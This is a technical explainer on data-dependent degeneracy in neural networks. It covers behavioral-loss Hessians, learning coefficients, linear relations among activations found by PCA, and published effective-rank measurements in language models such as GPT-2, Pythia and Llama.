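# Data-dependent sources of degeneracy in trained neural networks

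## What makes a parameter direction free

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the function gives good outputs on a collection of example inputs. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and after training many can change, alone or in combination, without affecting the outputs. Such a network is called degenerate. Degeneracy is relevant to how far engineers can compress a network, how complicated a function it has learned, and which parts of its weights researchers can ignore when working out how it computes its answers.

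Some parameter directions are free for every possible input because of the architecture, while others are free only because of the particular inputs the network sees. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found a simple case of the second kind in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. Several pixels are never used in their validation images, so the weights leaving those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's output on those images. These weights would matter if even one image used those pixels.

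### The network and its built-in symmetries

Most of the theory uses a fully connected ReLU network. Each layer holds a list of numbers called activations. To compute neuron i of the next layer, the network multiplies every activation aⱼ by a weight Wᵢⱼ and adds up the results:

pᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ

This sum is the neuron's preactivation. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function keeps a positive preactivation and replaces a negative one with zero, so the neuron's activation is max(0, pᵢ). The final layer usually omits the ReLU, and its K values are the network's outputs. Each neuron also adds a constant, the bias, to its sum. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) folds the biases into the weights by giving each layer one extra activation that always equals 1.

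An architecture-wide symmetry is a parameter change that preserves the function for all inputs and all weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known ones in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. One is swapping two neurons of a layer, together with all their weights. Another is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, which preserves the function because ReLU(cp) = c·ReLU(p). The rescaling is continuous, so it gives one free direction per hidden neuron, while the swap gives none because it jumps between separate points in parameter space.

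Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a larger built-in symmetry in their attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. A head's value matrix maps its input into a small internal space, and its output matrix maps the result back out. Only the product of the two matrices affects the network, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. If the internal space has d dimensions, this gives each head d² free directions, or 4,096 for d = 64.

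Data-dependent degeneracy is whatever freedom exists only for particular weights on a particular set of inputs. The transformation may itself depend on the inputs, and it carries no guarantee for any others. (There is also an in-between kind. A ReLU neuron that computes max(0, ax + b) outputs zero for every x both at a = 0, b = 0 and at a = 0, b = −1, and no rescaling connects the two. That freedom holds for all inputs, but only at special weights.)

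### Behavioral loss and its second derivatives

Finding free directions requires a measure of how far the outputs move when the parameters do. The training loss is a poor choice. Two networks can have the same average loss and make different mistakes, and a network whose training stopped early does not sit at a minimum of the training loss anyway. Bushnaq and colleagues use a behavioral loss instead, which compares a changed network with the original one. Write θ for the full list of N parameters, θ₀ for their trained values, and f(x; θ) for the outputs on input x. Over a dataset of n inputs,

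L(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

This measure is zero at θ₀ by construction. It is zero elsewhere only if the changed network gives the same outputs as the original on every input in the dataset. It does not depend on the correct answers. Language models output probabilities over the next word or word fragment, so a natural replacement for the squared difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities, which Scherlis and Belrose use.

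The behavior of L close to θ₀ depends on its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Take any two parameters u and v. Differentiating once gives

∂L/∂u = (2/n) Σₓ Σₖ (fₖ(x; θ) − fₖ(x; θ₀)) · ∂fₖ/∂u

and differentiating again gives

∂²L/∂u∂v = (2/n) Σₓ Σₖ [ (∂fₖ/∂u)(∂fₖ/∂v) + (fₖ(x; θ) − fₖ(x; θ₀)) · ∂²fₖ/∂u∂v ]

At θ₀ the difference in the second term is zero, and what remains is

∂²L/∂u∂v = (2/n) Σₓ Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂u)(∂fₖ/∂v)

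Each parameter has a list of nK numbers, which give the sensitivity of each output to that parameter on each input. The Hessian's entries are the average products of pairs of these lists, so the Hessian is a Gram matrix of the weight gradients, up to a constant. Bushnaq and colleagues omit the factor 2 from the formula, which does not affect the rank. The derivation assumes that no input in the dataset puts a ReLU exactly at its corner, where the derivative does not exist.

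The second derivative of L along a direction d in parameter space is (2/n) Σₓ Σₖ (d · ∇fₖ(x))². A sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero, so d is Hessian-flat exactly when moving along it leaves every output on each of the inputs unchanged to first order.

### How much freedom comes from scarce data

That sum has nK terms, and each can remove at most one dimension from the space of flat directions. So at least N − nK independent directions are Hessian-flat, whatever the network has learned. The digits network of Scherlis and Belrose has 4,810 parameters and ten possible answers, so with 100 images at least 3,810 independent directions are flat. With 481 or more images, N − nK is zero or negative, and the bound no longer guarantees any flat directions.

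Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a stronger statement for smooth activation functions. If a network has more parameters (N) than data points (n) and can fit the data perfectly, the set of perfect fits is generically a smooth surface of dimension N − n, or N − nK with K outputs. The Hessian of the loss at these fits then has exactly the same number of zero eigenvalues. "Generically" here means that the result may require an arbitrarily small change to the training labels. This matters here because the change removes the special cases in which the gradients are linearly dependent and the network has more free directions than the number of data points implies.

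Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give an explicit recipe for moving along this kind of surface. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of H neurons, D inputs and K outputs, where H is larger than the number n of data points. The recipe starts with n hidden neurons whose activations on the n data points form an invertible matrix. Every weight of the other H − n neurons can then be changed by any amount, because a unique setting of the chosen neurons' outgoing weights restores all the outputs on those points exactly. The resulting family of parameter settings has (H − n)(K + D) dimensions. Without biases, the network has N = H(K + D) parameters, so the family has nD fewer dimensions than N − nK. The difference is the number of incoming weights that the recipe holds fixed in the chosen neurons.

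None of this applies to a language model on a realistic amount of text, because the output values far outnumber the parameters. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, on 10,926 tokens. With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, that gives over 500 million output values. Any free direction in such a network has to come from linear dependence among the gradients. The rank of the matrix of these gradients is the batch functional dimension, and a later section gives exact counts of it.

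### Flat to second order is weaker than free

A parameter direction is free if the parameters can move some finite distance along it without changing the outputs on the chosen data. The path can be curved. For example, rescaling a neuron keeps the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight constant, so the two weights trace a hyperbola. Every free direction is Hessian-flat, because the outputs are constant along the path and their derivative along it is therefore zero.

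A Hessian-flat direction is not necessarily free. For example, the network f(x) = (wx)² has a single parameter w, with trained value w = 0. The derivative of the output with respect to w is 2wx², which is zero at w = 0 for every input. The behavioral loss is w⁴ times the average of x⁴, so its Hessian is also zero there. But any other value of w changes the output on every nonzero input, so the parameter is not free.

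Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that a continuous group of smooth transformations keeps the outputs constant if and only if the derivative of the outputs in the direction of motion is zero at every parameter point. The example doesn't meet this condition because the derivative is zero only at w = 0.

Counting zero eigenvalues of the Hessian fails in a different way for f(x) = uvx with u and v both at zero. The Hessian of the loss is again zero. Either parameter can move freely while the other stays at zero, but moving both changes the output, so the zero-loss set is a cross formed by the u and v axes. The count gives two free parameters, although only one can move at a time. In the first example, it gives one when the correct number is zero.

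In both cases the rank of the gradient matrix is zero at the trained weights and rises as soon as the weights move in a general direction. If instead the rank is constant throughout a neighborhood of θ₀, the constant rank theorem implies that the weights that leave the outputs unchanged form a smooth surface there, and every Hessian-flat direction is tangent to it. This can fail only at points where the rank is lower than it is nearby. Such points arise naturally in trained networks, since a weight of zero is enough to produce one.

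### The learning coefficient and the tolerance ε

A count that gives sensible answers in these cases comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are not uniquely determined by the function they compute. The idea is to measure volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around θ₀ where the loss is below ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent that describes how fast:

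λ = limit, as ε → 0, of ε · (d/dε) log V(ε)

In the simplest cases V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the version of λ for a neighborhood of a single minimum and interpreted it in terms of bits. When ε is small, specifying the parameters takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved.

If the loss grows quadratically in all N parameters, the learning coefficient λ is N/2. If some parameters are free and the loss grows quadratically in the rest, λ is half the number of the rest, so 2λ acts as a count of the parameters that matter. For (wx)², the loss is below ε when |w| is less than a constant times ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and the count is one half. A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the general pattern, λ = 1/(2k) for a loss of w^(2k), and points out that second derivatives cannot distinguish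 k = 2 from any higher k.

| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Rank of Hessian | λ | 2λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| u²v² (the cross) | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, 2λ is at least the rank of the Hessian and at most N minus the dimension of any smooth surface through θ₀ on which the outputs don't change. These bounds are easier to find than λ itself, and when they are equal, they determine λ without singular learning theory.

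The limit ε → 0 is awkward for real networks, where exact dependence is rare and near-dependence is what one finds. Bushnaq and colleagues drop the limit. They define λ(ε) as the same expression evaluated at a chosen ε, and the effective parameter count as 2λ(ε) for the behavioral loss. Their illustration is a single parameter with loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, where c is much smaller than 1.

The two terms are equal at |w| = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so the crossover between regimes is at ε of about c⁴. For ε well above that, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4), and the effective parameter count is 1/2. For ε well below it, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/2)/c, and the count is 1. The paper misprints the crossover as c^(1/4), which is 0.56 at c = 0.1 instead of about 0.0001, and misprints the second volume with c² in the denominator. Solving for λ(ε) exactly at c = 0.1 gives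 an effective count of 0.52 at ε = 0.01, 0.72 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.99 at ε = 0.000001.

So the same weight can count as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on how large a change in the outputs we treat as negligible. The threshold also matters for ordinary quadratic directions. If the loss along a direction is h·w² and the parameters can plausibly range over a distance R, that direction looks free when hR² is below ε. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of ε as an open problem. They suggest basing it on the question being studied, for example by using how much networks differ when trained on the same task from different random starts.

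Measurements have not yet established how degenerate language models are. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around Pythia 31M at a range of KL tolerances ε and found a slope consistent with N/2, which would mean no visible degeneracy. They suspect this is because they used KL divergence instead of the more degenerate training loss, or because their Gaussian weighting of parameter space cuts off flat directions by design. A simpler explanation may be that their method measures how far one can go from θ₀ along randomly sampled directions. A random direction nearly always has some component that affects the outputs, so the distance along it grows as the square root of ε. Raising that distance to the power N gives a slope of N/2 even when many free directions exist, so the result is weak evidence either way.

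Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, argue that when λ is small relative to N, the low-loss region is large, so coarse rounding of the weights should do little harm. By their argument, each parameter needs roughly (λ/N)·log₂(1/ε) bits. They rounded the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and recorded the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in training-type loss within 0.5. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient (R² = 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real across checkpoints of the same model, but it does not establish their absolute size, and Urdshals and colleagues expect the estimated and true values to differ. Lau and colleagues could check their estimator against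 known answers only in deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, and found it accurate there up to 100 million parameters.

### Where the dependence comes from

The idea of tracing flatness to dependent gradients developed on AI safety forums in 2022. That May, Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, considered networks with one output and called the gradient of that output on one input, with respect to the parameters, a "behavioral gradient". Each input fixes one output value and so removes at most one dimension from the set of parameters that behave identically. If the behavioral gradients of several inputs are linearly dependent, the inputs together remove fewer dimensions, which can leave more parameter directions free.

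Hebbar proposed information loss inside the network as the cause. Suppose several inputs produce identical activations at some layer. The network treats them identically from there on, so their gradients are the same for all later weights and can differ only for the earlier ones. If there are P earlier weights, these gradients span at most P + 1 dimensions, so any group of more than P + 1 such inputs must have linearly dependent gradients. Hebbar also reported that in networks of about 20 parameters trained on four data points, the dimension of the solution set did not predict well which solution training would find.

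In August, other researchers published a follow-up that interpreted the gradients as the features a network uses. For a network that computes θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃cos(x), the gradients are 1, x and cos(x), and the Hessian contains the averages of their products over the data. Large, independent features make the minimum narrow, while redundant features leave flat directions.

Spencer Becker-Kahn, commenting under Hebbar's post, objected that the Hessian formula holds only for squared error or something proportional to it. For a general loss ℓ of the outputs, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ sits between the two gradient factors and weights the outputs differently. The objection is correct and applies equally to the August argument. The middle matrix changes the sizes of the eigenvalues, but it changes the number of zero eigenvalues only if it has zero eigenvalues itself. This happens for KL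 divergence on a language model's output scores. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, so a parameter change that does only this is flat under KL but not under squared error. Becker-Kahn also doubted that general facts about smooth functions could reveal much about deep learning, and noted that Hebbar had argued that information loss leads to dependent gradients, which leaves open whether dependent gradients must come from information loss.

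Bushnaq and colleagues answered part of that doubt in 2024 by using the structure of the layers. Hebbar had compared the gradients of different inputs. They compared the gradients of different weights, which are the columns of the same matrix where Hebbar's are the rows, so the rank is the same. The advantage is that a weight gradient factors. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the outputs only through the preactivation pᵢ, and it enters pᵢ multiplied by aⱼ. By the chain rule,

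∂fₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂fₖ/∂pᵢ) · aⱼ

The first factor is a downstream derivative, which measures how a small change in neuron i's preactivation affects output k. The second is the activation that the weight multiplies. Both vary across inputs, and dependence in either one makes weight gradients dependent.

If the activations of a layer satisfy a fixed linear relation on all the data, changing a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to the relation's coefficients leaves the neuron's preactivation exactly the same. If the downstream derivatives satisfy such a relation, the weights can be changed so that the effects on later layers cancel, but only to first order, so the direction may be Hessian-flat without being free.

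A parameter direction can also be free when two ReLU neurons have matching firing patterns, meaning that they are on for exactly the same inputs. Whether a neuron is on affects both its activation and whether changes in its preactivation reach the output. The on-off pattern therefore appears in the gradients of its incoming weights, through the downstream derivative, and in the gradients of its outgoing weights, through the activation. When two neurons share the pattern, changes to the incoming weights of one can cancel changes to the outgoing weights of the other, even if no linear relation holds within either layer. Bushnaq and colleagues offer these three mechanisms as a starting point and do not expect them to account for all the degeneracy in real networks.

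## Linearly dependent activations

When one activation in a layer is a fixed combination of the others, the weights that multiply these activations are partly redundant. A linear relation is a list of coefficients c₁, c₂, …, not all zero, such that

Σⱼ cⱼ aⱼ(x) = 0 for every input x in the dataset.

Take any neuron i of the next layer and add t·cⱼ to each of its incoming weights Wᵢⱼ, where t is any number. The new preactivation is

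Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ + t cⱼ) aⱼ = pᵢ + t Σⱼ cⱼ aⱼ = pᵢ

The preactivation stays the same, so nothing later in the network changes. Each neuron in the next layer can have its own value of t. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one relation therefore frees as many parameters as the next layer has neurons, and r independent relations free r times as many.

This argument involves no derivatives, so it holds at any distance, not only to second order. The free directions are straight lines, and moving along several at once also leaves the outputs unchanged, so together they form a plane of equal outputs. The earlier weights have to stay fixed because they determine the activations. The argument does not use the ReLU, so it applies to any activation function.

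### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has three activations with a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on all the data, so a₁ + a₂ − a₃ = 0, with coefficients (1, 1, −1). The next layer has four neurons, with twelve incoming weights in total. If the first neuron has weights (2, 0, 1), its preactivation is 2a₁ + a₃, which equals 3a₁ + a₂. Adding 5·(1, 1, −1) gives the weights (7, 5, −4), and 7a₁ + 5a₂ − 4a₃ also equals 3a₁ + a₂. A different multiple of (1, 1, −1) can be added to each neuron's weights without changing its preactivation on the data, so only eight of the twelve dimensions of weight space affect the preactivations.

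Adding the multiple that makes the third weight zero gives (3, 1, 0) for the first neuron. Doing the same for all four neurons disconnects a₃ from the next layer without changing any output on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues use this construction to remove connections from a network. It works for any activation that is a linear combination of others. The simplest linear relation has only one nonzero coefficient, so the corresponding neuron always outputs zero.

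*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes the same freedom geometrically. A ReLU neuron is on for activation vectors on one side of a hyperplane and off for those on the other. If all the activation vectors lie in a smaller flat subspace, only the hyperplane's intersection with that subspace matters, so the hyperplane can rotate around that intersection. The paper also proves that, under two conditions on the hyperplane's placement, the linear dependence need only hold where the neuron is on.

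This weaker requirement can give many more free directions on a finite dataset. A neuron with 100 incoming weights that is on for only 10 inputs has at least 90 free directions among those weights, because only 10 preactivations have to stay fixed. This can happen even when the Gram matrix of all the activations has full rank. But each direction is free only until moving along it turns the neuron on for another input, whereas directions that come from a linear relation on all the data have no such limit.

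Grigsby and colleagues also drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small ReLU networks and estimated how many parameters independently affect the function. In some architectures, the counts clustered at values about one layer width apart. A single linear relation among a layer's activations would produce this spacing, because it removes one independent parameter for each neuron in the next layer. They list such a relation as one of two possible causes and leave the question open.

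### When the relation is only approximate

Exact relations are rare in real networks, so suppose instead that a₃ = a₁ + a₂ + r, where the residual r varies between inputs and has a root-mean-square size of 0.01. Adding t·(1, 1, −1) to a neuron's weights now changes its preactivation by −t·r. If the four neurons are the network's outputs, the behavioral loss is

L = 0.0001 · (t₁² + t₂² + t₃² + t₄²)

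The loss is 0.0001 with t = 1 for one neuron, 0.0004 with t = 1 for all four, and 0.01 with t = 10 for one neuron, so these weights can move a long way before the outputs change noticeably. The vector (1, 1, −1) has length √3, so a move of length 1 gives a third of the loss at t = 1. If the four neurons are in the middle of a network, the ReLU cannot enlarge the change, but later layers can magnify or shrink it.

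The general rule follows by the same steps. Let c have length 1, and let s be the root-mean-square size of the combination Σⱼ cⱼ aⱼ over the data. Moving one neuron's weights a distance t along c changes its preactivation by t·s on average, at a loss of about t²s². Setting this equal to the tolerance ε gives t = ε^(1/2)/s. If s = ε^k, then

t = ε^(1/2 − k)

For ε = 0.0001, the rule gives these distances:

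| Size s of the activations along c | k | Distance the weights can move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3/4 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 |

Bushnaq and colleagues set the threshold at s = ε^(1/2). In directions where s is below this, weights can move by more than about 1 with negligible effect on the loss, and each such direction lowers the effective parameter count by the number of neurons in the next layer. The threshold is not sharp, and it assumes that weights have a typical size of about 1. If they could plausibly range over 10, only directions with s at most ε^(1/2)/10 would lower the count.

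### Finding relations with principal component analysis

A relation can involve hundreds of neurons, so looking at pairs will not find it. The activation Gram matrix G contains all of them at once. Its entries are the averages over the data of the products of pairs of activations:

Gⱼₖ = (1/n) Σₓ aⱼ(x) aₖ(x)

For any direction c, cᵀGc equals s², the mean square of Σⱼ cⱼ aⱼ. It is zero exactly when c is a linear relation. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the value of s² along its eigenvector. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of independent relations, and eigenvalues below ε correspond to nearly free directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is this calculation, usually done after subtracting the average activation vector.

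Suppose the data in the example produce only the activation vectors (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), equally often. The eigenvectors of G are then (1, 1, 2), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −1), with eigenvalues 3, 1/3 and 0. The zero eigenvalue results from the relation a₃ = a₁ + a₂. The direction (1, 1, 2) accounts for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, but moving weights along (1, −1, 0) still changes the outputs considerably, because the activations have a root-mean-square component of 0.58 in that direction.

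In practice, one rotates the activations so that each coordinate is a principal direction and rotates the weights to match. The weights that multiply a zero-variance coordinate can then take any value, although weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, pushes them towards zero. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses this rotation in the first step of a method for interpreting networks. That step centers the activations, rotates them, drops the directions with near-zero variance and rescales the rest to equal variance.

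#### Centering and the bias

Centering the three vectors in the example changes the eigenvalues from 3, 1/3 and 0 to 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The relation still holds, but the split between the two nonzero eigenvalues changes from 90–10 to 50–50, because most of the apparent concentration came from the average vector.

Centering can also add a zero eigenvalue. Suppose a₁ + a₂ = 1 on every input, with a₁ varying. The Gram matrix of a₁ and a₂ then generally has no zero eigenvalue, but the centered Gram matrix does. If the next layer has biases, each of its neurons has a free parameter t, because adding t to both weights and subtracting t from the bias leaves the preactivation unchanged. Without biases, adding t to both weights changes the preactivation by t.

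Treating the biases as weights on a constant activation of 1 removes the special case, because the relation becomes a₁ + a₂ − 1 = 0 and the ordinary rule applies. In general, centered PCA finds as many relations as the uncentered Gram matrix does when that matrix includes the constant activation. For a layer without biases, the uncentered matrix of the activations alone is the right one to use. Centering changes the number of zero eigenvalues by at most one, which hardly matters in a layer of thousands of neurons, but it can greatly change the percentages of variance.

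GPT-2's activations satisfy one exact linear relation by design. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each activation vector's coordinates from every coordinate, so the coordinates then sum to zero. Ignoring learned scales and shifts, this means one incoming weight of each neuron in the next layer can be chosen freely, because the other weights can compensate. The relation holds for all inputs and all weights, so it is not data-dependent.

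### More features than dimensions

Many interpretability researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is a surname", which the network represents by adding a particular vector to the layer's activations. Under superposition, the layer has more of these vectors than dimensions, and the network can tolerate the overlap because few features are present at once.

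Superposition tends to remove exact linear dependence between activations. If the features vary independently, the variance of the activations along a direction c is the sum of each feature's variance times the squared component of its vector along c. This is zero only if c is perpendicular to every feature vector. No such direction exists if the feature vectors span the layer's activation space, as they usually do when there are more features than dimensions.

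Approximate linear relations can remain, but rare features make them hard to interpret. A feature that is present with strength 1 on one input in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 to the variance along its direction. If nothing else varies along that direction, the root-mean-square size is 0.01, as in the approximate example. Moving a weight by 1 along the direction raises the average loss by 0.0001, but it changes the preactivation by 1 whenever the feature is present. Whether the weight can be treated as free therefore depends on how much errors on rare inputs matter.

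Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues tested the alternative assumption that networks have no more features than dimensions but don't align them with individual neurons. Their method isolated meaningful features in small networks trained on modular addition and on images, but it did not substantially improve interpretability in the small language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M. Superposition would predict this result, though the method could also have failed for other reasons.

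### Rank, spectrum and curved dimension

Papers that describe activations as "low-dimensional" can mean quite different things. Exact rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and only a drop in exact rank frees weights at any distance. Most published measures describe how fast the eigenvalues fall. Write v₁, v₂, … for the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The table applies the common measures to the three-vector example:

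| Measure | Formula | Uncentered (3, 1/3, 0) | Centered (1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact rank | number of nonzero vᵢ | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank from singular values | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), qᵢ = √vᵢ / Σ√vⱼ | 1.75 | 2 |
| Effective rank from variances | same, with qᵢ = vᵢ / Σvⱼ | 1.38 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ² | 1.22 | 2 |
| Stable rank | Σvᵢ / v₁ | 1.11 | 2 |
| Directions holding 90% | smallest sufficient number | 1 | 2 |

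All the uncentered values come from the same data, with the same single relation. The measures below exact rank compare the eigenvalues with one another, whereas the ε^k rule compares each eigenvalue with a fixed tolerance. For example, if two directions in a layer of 768 activations have a root-mean-square size of 59 and the other 766 have a size of 1, the two large directions hold 90% of the variance, yet none of the other 766 is free at ε = 0.0001.

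Other papers measure curved dimension, usually called intrinsic dimension. It is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie. The TwoNN estimator, for instance, infers it from how much farther each point's second-nearest neighbor is than its nearest. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this quantity from linear dimension, which it measures as the number of principal directions needed to account for 99% of the variance.

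Low curved dimension does not by itself allow a neuron's weights to change without changing its preactivation. For example, the activations (t, t², t³), where t is a single varying number, have curved dimension 1. Changing the neuron's weights by (c₁, c₂, c₃) changes its preactivation by c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³, which is zero for every t only if c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all zero, because the three activations are linearly independent.

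Language models also have low curved dimension relative to their width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak curved dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths of 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38 for widths of 768 to 4,096. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) has the clearest comparison with linear dimension, which is around 1,000 and grows in proportion to the width, while curved dimension is about 10 regardless of model size. The activations in these models lie on a low-dimensional surface that curves through many linear dimensions, so their low curved dimension is not evidence of free weights.

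### Classifiers and early compression results

Image classifiers come closest to exact relations. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse: when training continues long after a classifier gets every training example right, the activations of its last hidden layer converge to a single vector for each class. After centering, ten class vectors span at most nine dimensions. A last hidden layer of 512 neurons would then have at least 503 near-exact relations, which free 5,030 of the 5,130 weights and biases in the output layer. The remaining 100 are just enough to set the ten outputs for each of the ten classes.

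*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng et al., 2022) proves that the rank of the derivative from the input to a layer cannot increase with depth. This limits the dimension of the curved manifold on which the activations lie, but they may still span many linear dimensions.

SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses PCA to compress language models. It rotates the weights to match the principal directions of the activations and deletes the directions with the least variance. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. Accuracy is a coarser test than behavioral loss, since a model's probabilities can change substantially without changing its answers.

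Simple data can also concentrate a transformer's activations in a few directions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines small transformers trained on sequences from a simple random process. Just before the output layer, three principal directions explain 89% to 99% of the variance in activations, depending on the process's settings.

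### Residual streams and attention outputs

In a transformer, each token has a vector called the residual stream, to which attention layers and fully connected layers (MLPs) alternately add their outputs. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million activation vectors from each of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in several language models. They centered the vectors, excluded those with extreme norms and computed effective rank from the singular values.

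In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on the web text, code and papers of the SlimPajama dataset, attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the width. MLP outputs and the residual stream are near 90%. The following percentages come from the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues report for the middle layers of other models:

| Model | Text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
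| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | SlimPajama | 768 | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia 160M | SlimPajama | 768 | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia 2.8B | SlimPajama | 2,560 | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | SlimPajama | 2,560 | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | GitHub code | 4,096 | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | general Chinese text | 4,096 | 58% | 87% | 77% |

Wang and colleagues describe the low rank of attention outputs as universal, and it appears in every row. Their claim that the residual stream is close to full rank is less well supported, because in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output.

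None of these results shows exact rank loss. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, every singular value of the MLP output and the residual stream exceeds 1% of the largest, as do 74.7% of those of the attention output. The 1% threshold is about the rounding precision of bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, so the remaining quarter of the attention output's singular values are small but not necessarily zero.

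Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs. They replaced the activations with zeros, added back the principal directions from largest to smallest, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Recovering 99% of it took 39.1% of the directions in the attention output, 95.3% in the MLP output and 96.9% in the residual stream.

However, the low rank of attention outputs frees few weights directly. The network adds each attention output to the residual stream before any later weight matrix multiplies it, so a linear relation frees weights only if it holds for the sum. In the residual stream, the model could do without about 3% of the directions, or 127 of 4,096. By the counting rule, about 3% of the weights that multiply the stream at that point would then be nearly free. Even this estimate depends on a loose tolerance. If zeroing the stream raised the loss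 by 10, for example, the tolerance would allow an error of 0.1.

The low rank also comes only partly from the data. An attention layer multiplies the combined outputs of its heads by an output matrix. Wang and colleagues split the variance along each direction into a factor from the heads and a factor from this matrix, and found that the matrix causes most of the drop in variance among the directions with the least variance. To the extent that the matrix has low rank, the attention outputs stay in a small subspace for every input.

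### Hidden activations of MLPs

An MLP's hidden activations are a better place to look for free weights, because the MLP's output matrix multiplies them directly. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-architecture models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and varied the number of hidden neurons. They computed effective rank from variances, which gives lower values than computing it from singular values, as Wang and colleagues did.

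In the 70M model with 2,048 hidden neurons, the effective rank was 338 and the participation ratio was 13. In the 250M model with 3,072 hidden neurons, they were 717 and 29. Across all sizes and widths, effective rank ranged from about 11% to 43% of the number of hidden neurons. Effective rank grew almost in proportion to layer width, while the participation ratio grew more slowly and irregularly. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening an MLP mainly adds low-variance directions.

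This is promising for degeneracy, since each unused direction in the 70M model would free 512 weights, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. But Jha and Reagen did not delete the low-variance directions or compare their sizes with a tolerance, so we can't tell from their results how many weights are free.

The clearest case of rank collapse in these experiments was a failed training run of a 250M model that applied normalization after each layer instead of before. The model was stable when its MLPs had as many hidden neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. With 2.67 or 4 times as many, almost all the variance moved into one or two directions within a few thousand training steps. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 27 to more than 1,400. Constraining the size of the MLP weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to about 25.

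Exact linear relations do exist among an MLP's preactivations. GPT-2 small computes 3,072 preactivations from 768 coordinates, so after centering they satisfy at least 2,304 such relations. These relations don't leave any weights in the output matrix free to vary, because the activation function is applied first and generally breaks them. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 models they trained on Python code. The variance of the preactivations was concentrated in a few directions, and both ReLU and the smoother GELU spread it over many more.

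### Queries, keys and values

Attention heads compare a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, and use the resulting scores to average the tokens' value vectors. If all the keys in a head satisfy a linear relation c·k = 0, adding any multiple of c to a query changes none of the scores. The query matrix then has one free weight for each coordinate of the residual stream. A linear relation among the values also frees weights in the head's output matrix, because averages of the values satisfy that relation too.

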